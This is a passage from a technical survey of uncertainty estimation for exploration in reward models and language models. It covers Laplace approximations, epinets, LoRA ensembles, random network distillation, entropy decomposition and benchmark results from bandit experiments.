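where $v_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$. The factor $s_i$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the predicted score difference. It is 0.25 when the model predicts an even split and about 0.05 when one response leads by 3 points, because a comparison with a predictable result carries less information. The uncertainty of a response with features $h$ is $\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}$, which is the elliptical width again.

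In practice, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors $s_i$ because they change whenever the estimated weights change, which would require recomputing the whole sum. Since no $s_i$ exceeds 0.25, leaving them out makes the variance at least about four times too small in well-covered directions. Rescaling the bonus corrects this only on average, because the right factor varies across directions.

Comparisons also provide no information about features that both responses share, so the width for a single response never shrinks in those directions, even though they don't affect which response wins. The width for the difference between two responses avoids this problem.

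The Laplace approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, and its accuracy depends on how well the curvature at the top of that peak predicts the shape further away. The last-layer version also treats the features as certain.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network (ENN) takes an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index, and its output varies with $z$ where the network is uncertain. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ selects a member. To make a joint prediction, an ENN multiplies the probabilities of several outcomes at a fixed $z$, then averages the products over $z$. This allows the outcomes to depend on one another, as they must in the rabbit-or-duck example.

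The epinet of Osband and colleagues is a small network that turns an existing model into an ENN. The combined output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma_{\text{train}}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma_{\text{prior}}(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the output of the large base network and $\phi(x)$ contains features from inside it, such as its last hidden layer. The two $\sigma$ terms make up the epinet: $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is trained, while $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$ is a fixed random network that plays the same role as a randomized prior function. Each training step draws several values of $z$ and reduces the average loss over them. On well-covered inputs, the predictions must fit the data for every likely $z$, so they vary less with $z$, while on unfamiliar inputs the variation from the fixed network remains.

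The epinet's errors do not change the base network's features, and Osband and colleagues found that this made training more reliable. Since $z$ enters only the epinet, one pass through the large network is enough for any number of draws of $z$. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses an epinet with two hidden layers of 15 units and an index of eight numbers in small test problems. The trainable part of an epinet that size, attached to 4,096 features and a single reward output, would have about 62,000 weights, compared with nine billion for another full ensemble member. For approximate Thompson sampling, the learner draws one $z$, holds it fixed through an episode and takes the actions with the highest predicted values.

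Nothing guarantees that the variation left after training matches the posterior. That variation depends on the fixed network, whose design Osband and colleagues consider essential, and on what the base network's features contain.

### Separate heads and LoRA adapters

Members of an ensemble can share most of a language model. In one common design for reward models, each member is a small network, or head, that reads the same frozen features from that model. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting weights, much as the penalty in the linear example kept each draw near its own $\tilde\theta$. Without something like this penalty, the heads could converge on the same answer even for inputs unlike the training data.

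The heads of a reward ensemble also need a common zero point. Suppose one head scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both put the first response 1 point ahead, yet their scores for it have a standard deviation of 2.8. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a second penalty that pulls the scores in each comparison toward an average of zero.

LoRA adapters allow members to differ throughout the network. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter leaves $W$ unchanged and adds a product $BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. With $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in $W$. If every matrix in the nine-billion-weight model had this shape, one adapter would take about 70 MB, and ten would add 0.7 GB to the 18 GB of the shared model.

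In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) interpret the trained adapters as a rough posterior. The prior is a normal distribution centered on the pretrained weights, which corresponds to a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|BA\|^2$ for each matrix. A large $\lambda$ keeps all ensemble members close to the pretrained model, so they may agree only because none has moved far, while a small $\lambda$ allows fine-tuning to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Balabanov and Linander choose $\lambda$ by the fit to held-out data.

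Disagreement within such an ensemble reflects uncertainty about what fine-tuning changed, but all members start with the same pretraining errors. The way members share weights also affects how much they differ. BatchEnsemble, an older method, saves memory by multiplying one jointly trained matrix by a simple pattern for each member. Gillis and Trappenberg report that its members made nearly identical predictions because the shared weights dominated training. LoRA ensembles don't train the large matrix jointly, but their members still differ only by low-rank changes to the same starting weights.

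Researchers have also applied the Laplace approximation to a single trained adapter. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the Hessian is too large even for one adapter. Kronecker factors reduce it, but for the matrix $A$ above, one factor is 8 by 8 and the other is 4,096 by 4,096, so the method needs a further low-rank compression. It also has to compute gradients through the model for each new input. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) inserts an $r$ by $r$ matrix between $B$ and $A$ and places uncertainty only on that matrix. With $r = 8$, each layer has 64 uncertain weights, and their full covariance would have 4,096 entries. However, the method treats the directions set by $B$ and $A$ as certain.

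### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures novelty by a network's error in predicting a function unrelated to the task. It trains a predictor network to match the outputs of a target network with fixed random weights on the inputs seen so far. The exploration bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small on familiar inputs and usually larger elsewhere. Because the target is a fixed function of the input, random rewards do not keep the bonus high. On the prompt about a fair coin, the error falls with training even though the toss remains unpredictable.

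This resembles an ensemble with prior functions, in which each trainable network must also learn to offset a random one. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the predictor and target are infinitely wide and have $K$ outputs each, half their average squared error has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ separately trained networks. With a specially constructed target, the errors are exact draws from the posterior of the linear model that such a wide network approximates.

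In small simulations with ten training points, the gap between the two quantities narrowed as the networks grew wider. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens at ordinary widths, where networks learn new features. Novelty and uncertainty about the reward can coincide at infinite width because the ensemble's variance depends only on the inputs, but they can differ in a network that learns which features matter for the reward.

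Novelty can be a poor guide to exploration, even in a linear problem. If a learner has observed $(1,0)$ nine times but never $(0.5,0)$, a count of past inputs treats $(0.5,0)$ as entirely new. But the squared width of the predicted reward at $(0.5,0)$ is only 0.025, because the earlier observations nearly determine that reward. In text, a string of random characters is more novel than any sensible answer but almost certainly worth less.

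### The assumption behind frozen features

Last-layer Laplace approximations, separate heads and epinets on a frozen model need little compute because they reuse the model's features. They therefore assume that those features already distinguish responses with different rewards.

Suppose that a model's features capture the topic and style of a mathematical answer but not whether its reasoning is valid. Every answer in a familiar style then has the features $(1,0)$, and half of these answers are correct. After 99 observations, the squared width is 0.01 and the estimated reward is close to 0.5. The method treats the remaining variation as chance, like the coin toss, and the bonus shrinks toward zero. But this uncertainty is epistemic, because a network that learned to recognize valid steps could tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. The method misses it because it treats the features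 as fixed.

Adding ensemble members would not help here. If two responses have identical features, each head must give them the same score, though the heads may disagree about what that score is. Conversely, if the features distinguish wordings that do not affect the reward, the learner spends its trials on new phrasings.

One remedy is to constrain the layers so that inputs far apart remain far apart in the feature space. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines this constraint with a probabilistic last layer. The constraint makes the network less likely to map an unfamiliar input close to familiar ones, but the distance between two inputs still doesn't measure how much their rewards differ. Another remedy is to start from features already trained for a similar task. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, methods that kept the features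 frozen benefited from starting with a model already trained as a reward model, while methods that also trained the earlier layers depended less on the starting model.

The elliptical formula is harder to use when the features also train, because the matrix $S$ summarizes past responses using the features they had at the time. Once the features change, the learner has to either run all those responses through the network again to recompute $S$ or compare new feature vectors with outdated ones.

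### Splitting entropy into two parts

All of these methods except random network distillation can supply several predictions for the same input, whether from ensemble members, dropout passes or draws of $z$. A standard formula separates their disagreement from the uncertainty that they share. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, $\mathcal H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ in bits. If $\bar p$ is the average of $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, then

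$$\mathcal H(\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \mathcal H(p_m) + I.$$

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty.

If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a question with two answers, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

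The mutual information is also how much one observed answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which member is right. At first the two members are equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. After one answer, the member that favored it is nine times as likely as the other, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. In the second case, an answer does not reduce the uncertainty, because both members gave it the same probability.

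The formula is only as good as the members, because the mutual information is zero if they all make the same mistake. It is also small when members disagree mildly. For (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) it is just 0.029 bits, although the members' most likely answers differ. Gillis and Trappenberg report criticism of the formula on this ground and describe alternatives that compare members in pairs. One alternative averages the KL divergence between members. It reacts more strongly to disagreement, but grows without limit as one member's probability for an answer approaches zero while another's does not.

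Entropies are hard to compute for long texts because they are sums over all possible responses. Balabanov and Linander avoid this problem by studying multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty mainly with a variance, on the grounds that mutual information has no tractable estimator for language models.

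Variance splits in a similar way. If each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance for the reward, the total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. Only the second part matters for exploration. Most reward models output a score without a variance, so their ensembles measure just this second part.

### Signals from a single model

Many methods for language models use only one set of weights. With a single member, the average prediction is that member's own prediction, so the mutual information is zero. The formula then attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even if the model has learned little about the question.

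Token entropy measures the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token. Balabanov and Linander give the example "The color of the sky is". Several colors are reasonable continuations, so the entropy stays high however much text the model trains on. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model's answers also tend to spread out when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. Entropy alone does not distinguish these two cases. The probability of a complete answer has the further drawback that it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer has probability 0.35 and a 100-token answer has probability 0.00003.

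Sampling several answers to the same prompt and checking how often they match removes some irrelevant variation from the uncertainty estimate. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, using a second model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and then computes the entropy over the groups. If a model is equally likely to answer "sofa" or "couch", its token entropy is 1 bit but its semantic entropy is zero.

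Grouping answers by meaning still does not distinguish the coin from the village railway station, because the semantic entropy is 1 bit for both. Agreement between samples also does not prove knowledge, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is or training it to predict whether its answers are correct. An honest reply would be 50% on both prompts, as would any calibrated probability. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe these reports as fragile, with calibration that worsens on unfamiliar material and under adversarial prompts.

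These signals can still be useful for other decisions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use them to decide when to decline a question, call a search tool or use more computation. The source of the uncertainty may matter less for these purposes, since a system may reasonably decline to answer either prompt. But if any of these signals were used as an exploration bonus, it would keep sending the learner back to the coin. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) observes that even publications that distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty generally compute the underlying probabilities and entropies in the same way for both.

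## Measurements of the uncertainty estimates themselves

No proof guarantees that these approximations are accurate for a full-size network, so researchers have to test them. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for comparison, so researchers use other tests. These tests measure different things, so an estimate can pass one and fail another.

### Checks that do not need the exact posterior

The closest substitute for the exact posterior is a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This algorithm treats the network's weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest. It repeatedly gives the ball a random push, follows the slope for a while and records where the ball ends up. With enough steps, the recorded positions become draws from the exact posterior. However, each step needs the gradient over all the training data, and *Understanding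 Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that we cannot know for sure that a run has been long enough.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used such sampling runs as a reference for methods that need less computation. The predictions of deep ensembles differed from the reference but were closer to it than those of standard variational inference. The reference is exact only for a given network and prior. If the network cannot represent the true function, even a perfect sampling run does not reveal that function.

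Synthetic data avoid this problem. A researcher draws a random function, generates training data from it, and compares a method's predictions with the true probabilities. However, real tasks may look nothing like these random functions.

Interval coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, so researchers use simulations or records with enough outcomes to estimate each average precisely. Coverage has to be read alongside interval width, because an interval from 0 to 1 contains every success rate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive reward-model intervals whose coverage approaches the stated level as comparisons accumulate, even when some annotators are less reliable than others. They assume that the reward is linear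 in known features and that the comparisons are independent samples. An exploring learner violates the second assumption because it chooses its own comparisons.

Calibration is the easiest check to run because it needs only predictions and outcomes. But a model that answers 50% to both the coin prompt and the village prompt passes it.

### One unknown action among a thousand

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* gives an example of why a learner needs more than good predictions of single rewards. The learner has 1,000 actions and knows that 999 of them give a reward of 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip each time. The last action gives the same reward every time, and that reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The correct prediction for the next reward is 0.5 for every action, so a learner that predicts only single rewards, even perfectly, has no reason to prefer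 the last action.

A learner that can't tell the last action from the others and picks at random needs about 1,000 rounds on average to reach it. In half of all cases the last action gives a reward of 1, and each round of delay then adds 0.5 to the regret, so the expected regret is about 250. A learner that predicts two rewards at once can identify the last action, as in the rabbit-or-duck example. It tries that action first and has an expected regret of 0.25.

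A test of joint predictions exposes this flaw only if it repeats inputs or groups related ones. Ten actions drawn at random from the thousand would include the last one only 1% of the time, and almost never twice.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) introduced a benchmark for uncertainty estimates. It generates data from random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, so the true probabilities are known. In the version described in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, each method predicts either one outcome or ten outcomes jointly. After tuning, most methods were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network on single predictions but differed significantly on joint ones. The epinet matched large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation. Osband and colleagues also report that ensembles needed prior functions to do well when data were scarce.

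The benchmark's designers also tested the methods on a bandit problem whose rewards came from a random network. Performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions. This is direct evidence that exploration needs good joint predictions, at least at this scale. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the tasks as small, artificial, and useful mainly as a sanity check. The epinet also had an advantage because its designers drew its fixed prior networks from the same distribution that generated the test data, which nobody could do for human preferences or mathematical proofs because that distribution is unknown.

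### Disagreement as models grow

Language models are millions of times larger than these test networks, and disagreement between ensemble members might vanish as networks grow. Kirsch gives the example of random forests, each of which averages many decision trees. As the number of trees in each forest increases, the disagreement between forests shrinks toward zero. Whether large neural networks follow the same pattern is an empirical question.

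Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that the effect of network size on estimated epistemic uncertainty depends on the estimation method. They measured this uncertainty as the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of ensemble member. On one family of image networks, it grew with network size under a form of variational inference but not under Monte Carlo dropout. On vision transformers, a different architecture, it shrank with size. The first two results are for the same family and dataset, so at least one of the two methods gets the effect of size wrong.

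The estimates usually fell along a power law as training data increased, but not always. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, the estimated uncertainty rose with more data. They also applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters on Phi-2, a small language model, and fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of data from two datasets. The estimated uncertainty stayed flat. They suggest that there was too little fine-tuning data to matter compared with the huge amount of pretraining data. An exploration bonus based on this estimate would not fall as the model learned.

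The most direct evidence on size comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They start from the average loss of the ensemble members when predicting the next token. Part of this loss is unavoidable because text is partly random, and the rest divides in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

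Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $E$ is the unavoidable loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction. If the combination averages log-probabilities, the visible part equals the members' average KL divergence from the combined prediction, so it measures their disagreement. The invisible part consists of errors that the members share. Suppose the members lose 1.00 on average, the combined prediction loses 0.95 and the unavoidable loss is 0.70. Disagreement measures only 0.05 of the 0.30 avoidable loss.

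Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts on web text from August 2026, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. In the public model families, disagreement shrank in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ lies between about 0.12 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore disagree 24% to 37% less. For one family whose members differ only in their random seed, $\gamma$ was 0.162. If that trend continued, a third of the disagreement would remain after a thousandfold increase in size.

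Disagreement therefore shrinks with model size, but slowly. In the family just mentioned, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 31% and the invisible part of the avoidable loss by 42%, so an ensemble of larger models reveals a greater share of the avoidable loss. These shares depend on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, but the disagreement measurements do not.

This result weakens the case that the agreement within large ensembles is unjustified, since their errors fall even faster than their disagreement. However, it concerns predicting ordinary text, not rewards. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also count errors due to a model's limited size as epistemic, although more data would not remove them from a model of that size.

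Their results are less favorable to low-compute ensembles. Models that shared more training before separating disagreed less, and this decline followed a separate power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles, whose members share all of pretraining, must be much less diverse than separately trained models. They extrapolate from models that continued ordinary training after separating, but their conclusion agrees with the flat estimates on Phi-2.

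### Four methods for reward models

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty in a reward model:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 20 small networks on shared frozen features | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 dropout patterns before the output layer of a DPO-trained policy | 4 billion |
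| Last-layer Laplace | Covariance of one linear head on frozen features | 32 billion |

The researchers started from two families of models. The Qwen3 models are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They tested the results on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

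Each method gives every response an interval, which is its estimated reward plus or minus a multiple of the spread. The multiple was 2 for the separate heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Laplace method. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

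$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident in 400 of those 800 answers and in 20 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is $400/840 - 20/360 \approx 0.42$.

A high score is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good, because the score also rises with accuracy. If the same model gave every response an interval of zero width, all its predictions would count as confident and it would score $800/840 - 200/360 \approx 0.40$, nearly as much as before. With zero-width intervals, a model that got 900 comparisons right would score 0.62.

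A separate check tests the calibration of the intervals. The two reward intervals imply an upper and a lower limit for the probability that one response beats the other. The researchers group comparisons with similar upper limits and measure how far the actual win rate exceeds the average limit. The check does not penalize limits that are too wide, and it misses intervals that are too narrow if the predictions themselves are accurate on average. With zero-width intervals, the limits equal the predicted probabilities, and the error on this check is half the ordinary calibration error. A model with an ordinary error of 0.02 would then just meet the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

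No method was best in every setting. The Laplace method had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the separate heads on UltraFeedback. The size of the starting model and its previous training mattered most. With general Qwen3 models, both methods with frozen features did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout. Models already trained as reward models made more accurate predictions and were more confident when correct.

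Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods. Ordinary calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and errors of the limits below 0.04, but the error of the limits rose sharply for the set of separate heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The researchers measured these estimates outside a training loop to avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning pushes a policy toward responses unlike those in the preference data, and a fixed benchmark provides little information about the quality of the estimates on such responses. The comparison also omits the quality of joint predictions, the property that correlated with good decisions in the Neural Testbed.

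### Uncertainty as missing outcomes

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, based on joint prediction. It treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about outcomes that nobody has observed yet, because a learner that knew every future outcome of every action would have nothing left to explore. The method trains a network to predict an action's next outcome from its earlier ones, then uses the network to generate the missing outcomes.

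The network draws an outcome at random from its prediction and adds it to the history as if it had happened. It then predicts the next outcome and continues to the end. The average of the observed and generated outcomes is one plausible value for the action. Repeating the process gives a range of plausible values.

If an action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the correct prediction for the next try after $s$ successes in $n$ tries is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. When outcomes are generated from these predictions, the first is a success with probability 1/2, and if it is, the second is a success with probability 2/3. Two successes therefore have probability 1/3, as do two failures and one of each. For a fair coin, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In sequences of 100 generated outcomes, about 96% of the coin's averages lie between 0.4 and 0.6, while the unknown action's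 averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The same calculation distinguishes the two weaker actions in the introductory bandit example. The predicted probability that the next try succeeds is 0.43 after 2 successes in 5 tries and 0.40 after 400 in 1,000. These predictions are almost equal, but the average success rate over a long generated future has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the first case and 0.015 in the second.

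To choose an action, the learner generates one future for each action and takes the action whose future has the highest average. If the predictor is exact, this is Thompson sampling.

The method fails if it generates only one outcome per action and picks the action with the highest outcome, because chance then dominates the choice. In simulations of this shortcut, regret kept growing at a constant rate. The method also fails if it averages many outcomes drawn independently from the same next-step prediction, because the average converges to the prediction itself and the learner becomes greedy. Multiplying an ordinary network's single predictions together would cause the same problem, since it also treats the outcomes as independent.

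### What the predictor must get right

The predictor must be accurate after any history it may be given, including those it generated itself. In effect, it must learn how much a few outcomes should change its predictions. Cai and colleagues train it on records of many past actions, each with a long sequence of outcomes, by minimizing the log loss over whole sequences. Their guarantee assumes that new actions resemble past ones, that the outcomes of one action carry no information about another, and that the order of an action's outcomes does not matter.

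Under these assumptions, with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, the expected regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K\,\Delta}{2}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the predictor's excess loss over a whole sequence compared with a perfect predictor. Unlike many results in reinforcement learning, this one does not require the training data to match the histories that the learner's own choices produce.

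The second term can be large even when the predictor's excess loss is small. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the first term is about 0.11. If the excess loss is only 0.00001 per outcome, $\Delta$ is 0.01 and the second term is about 0.22. This term doesn't shrink over time, and Cai and colleagues give an example where the loss does persist. A predictor that wrongly predicts poor outcomes for a good action almost never tries it, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

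Both terms also grow with the number of actions. A refinement of the bound for an exact predictor gives less weight to actions that almost certainly aren't the best, but it still contains a term of about $K/T$, which makes it useless when the actions are all possible texts. Fine-tuning data also rarely have the required form, because a typical response has one score or one comparison rather than a long sequence of outcomes.

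### The news recommendation test

Cai and colleagues tested the method on about 11,400 articles from a Microsoft news dataset. Each action is an article, and each outcome is whether a reader clicks. They shifted the click rates to center on 50%, trained on 9,122 articles and held out 2,280. For each held-out article, the methods gave an interval for its click rate without using any clicks on that article. Since the click rates were known, the researchers could measure how often the intervals contained them.

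All versions of the missing-data method reached the stated coverage without later adjustment. A version that processed the headline with a small language model gave slightly narrower intervals than one given only the article's category. A deep ensemble of 50 heads on top of a frozen language model, with each head trained on a bootstrapped dataset, had extremely poor coverage.

According to Cai and colleagues, the failure occurs because the ensemble estimates the average click rate of similar articles rather than each article's own rate. Suppose articles with a certain kind of headline have click rates between 30% and 70%, averaging 50%. After thousands of articles, every ensemble member predicts 50%, so the interval is narrow. That average is correct, but a new article may have a rate of 35%. Clicks on that article would reveal its rate, yet the ensemble treats the uncertainty as chance,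 as in the earlier example of frozen features.

In an appendix, the researchers brought the ensemble's coverage close to the stated level by adding prior functions to the heads and tuning the scale of those functions, so the test does not show that ensembles fail in general. The ensemble would still need retraining after each batch of clicks, whereas the missing-data method only adds the clicks to its history.

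Better intervals improved decisions only modestly. In 500 simulated tasks with ten articles each, the versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but Thompson sampling without headlines, starting from a uniform prior over click rates, came fairly close. Cai and colleagues suspect that headlines in this dataset carry too little information to show the method's full value.

In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on sequences of questions and answers about many people or objects, so that it could predict the answers for a new person or object. The data came from opinion polls, mathematics tests and a game of twenty questions. On all three, the model's confidence stayed close to its accuracy as it saw more answers.

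That check covers only single answers, but Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that depends on joint predictions. The model chose the question whose answer it expected to most reduce its uncertainty about a set of other questions, which requires predicting how one answer bears on another. The questions it chose led to more accurate predictions than random ones did, and the advantage was greatest for answers that few people give. However, the model chose from a list of only 20 questions, and its training data contained hundreds of answers to related questions, so the search was far easier than finding a good response among all possible texts.

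## Experiments in small decision problems and video games

Most experiments on exploration with neural networks predate large language models. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers tested the approximations described above on bandits with a few actions and on Atari 2600 games. These experiments measure how good a learner's decisions are, which tests of the uncertainty estimates alone cannot do.

### A Bayesian linear layer on learned features

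In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared about a dozen ways to approximate a posterior, using each for Thompson sampling in contextual bandits. They turned eight datasets into bandit problems. In one, the learner sees 22 attributes of a mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, and refusing gives 0. In several others, the learner guesses a category and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. All the neural methods used the same small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and by default trained it further every 20 rounds. The researchers ran each problem 50 times, with the inputs in a new order each time.

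One of the methods, NeuralLinear, trains an ordinary network to predict rewards, then applies exact Bayesian linear regression to the outputs of its last hidden layer. The learner updates the linear part after every round and the network less often. Each time the network changes, the learner passes all past inputs through the network again.

Since some of the datasets require little exploration, Riquelme and colleagues also designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit. Each input is a random point in a disc of radius 1. The first of five actions always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that when the point is more than $\delta$ from the center, one of them gives about 50, depending on the quadrant. With $\delta = 0.95$, about 10% of the points lie in this outer ring.

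The table gives total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, for versions with hand-picked settings. The learner identifies the state of a space shuttle's radiator system in Statlog and the type of forest on a plot of land in Covertype.

| Method | Statlog | Covertype | Wheel, $\delta = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear layer on learned features | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
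| Bayesian linear model of the raw inputs | 7.3 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 0.7 | 26.2 | 102.6 |
| Dropout | 2.4 | 30.7 | 108.2 |
| Variational inference | 12.6 | 58.2 | 102.4 |
| One network, always greedy | 2.9 | 27.7 | 104.7 |
| One network, occasional random actions | 2.1 | 27.4 | 85.4 |

On Covertype, a greedy network did slightly better than NeuralLinear, and Riquelme and colleagues conclude that the randomness of training often provides enough exploration. On the wheel, NeuralLinear had about a ninth of the greedy network's regret. A linear model of the raw inputs did equally well there, so the advantage came from the exact uncertainty estimate, not the learned features. The features did matter on Statlog, where the raw linear model had eight times as much regret as NeuralLinear. NeuralLinear was the only method in the table that did well on both Statlog and the wheel,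 but its regret on the wheel rose to 53% of that of random choice at $\delta = 0.99$.

The bootstrapped networks failed on the wheel because they often all selected the same action, as the construction of the bootstrap suggests. Every learner began by trying each action three times. With $\delta = 0.95$, there is a 74% chance that none of the twelve tries of the last four actions gives a reward of 50. In that case, all ten networks have data in which the first action is best, so they all select it, and picking a network at random does not change the action taken. Always taking the first action gives about 120% of the regret of random choice, so a method can score above 100. Tuning on another dataset lowered the bootstrap's regret to 63%, still far above NeuralLinear's.

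Variational inference had a different problem, incomplete training. Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, for which they could compute the best variational solution exactly. More training in each update reduced regret, but it stayed above that of the exact variational solution. Incomplete training hurt performance much more than the approximation itself did. A learner that must act before its uncertainty estimate has converged acts on the wrong estimate, and its actions then determine what data it gets.

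This feedback also makes it hard to judge an approximation by its distance from the exact posterior. A learner with a poor estimate may take one mediocre action thousands of times. Its regret is high, but its approximate posterior can still closely match the exact posterior given those data, because both have little uncertainty about that action and a lot about the others. *RewardUQ* could not show this effect because it tested a similar linear layer outside any training loop.

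### Joint predictions and regret

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeats the Neural Testbed's bandit experiment, in which a random network sets the rewards, and adds the epinet. The learner chose among 1,000 actions, each described by 100 random numbers. Six methods each played 50,000 rounds, and results were averaged over 30 runs. The correlation between the quality of a method's joint predictions on the Neural Testbed and its performance in the bandit was 0.73 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.81). For single predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21). The epinet had the lowest regret, ahead of large ensembles.

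The correlation is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the data points are repeated runs of only six methods and mainly reflect differences between those methods. The same pattern did appear on a second set of tasks, the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, which other researchers helped design and whose rewards do not come from random networks.

### A reward at the end of a chain

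In a bandit, each action earns its reward immediately, whereas a game player may need dozens of correct moves to get any reward. Suppose a corridor is $N$ steps long, the learner moves left or right at each step, an episode lasts $N$ steps, and only the far end gives a reward. A learner that moves at random reaches the far end with probability $2^{-N}$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average, or about a million for 20 steps and $10^{15}$ for 50.

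An uncertainty estimate for the next move does not solve this problem. If the learner has learned the layout of the corridor but not the size of the final reward, every move before the last gives it neither reward nor new information. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "deep exploration" for a learner's ability to plan several steps ahead to gain information.

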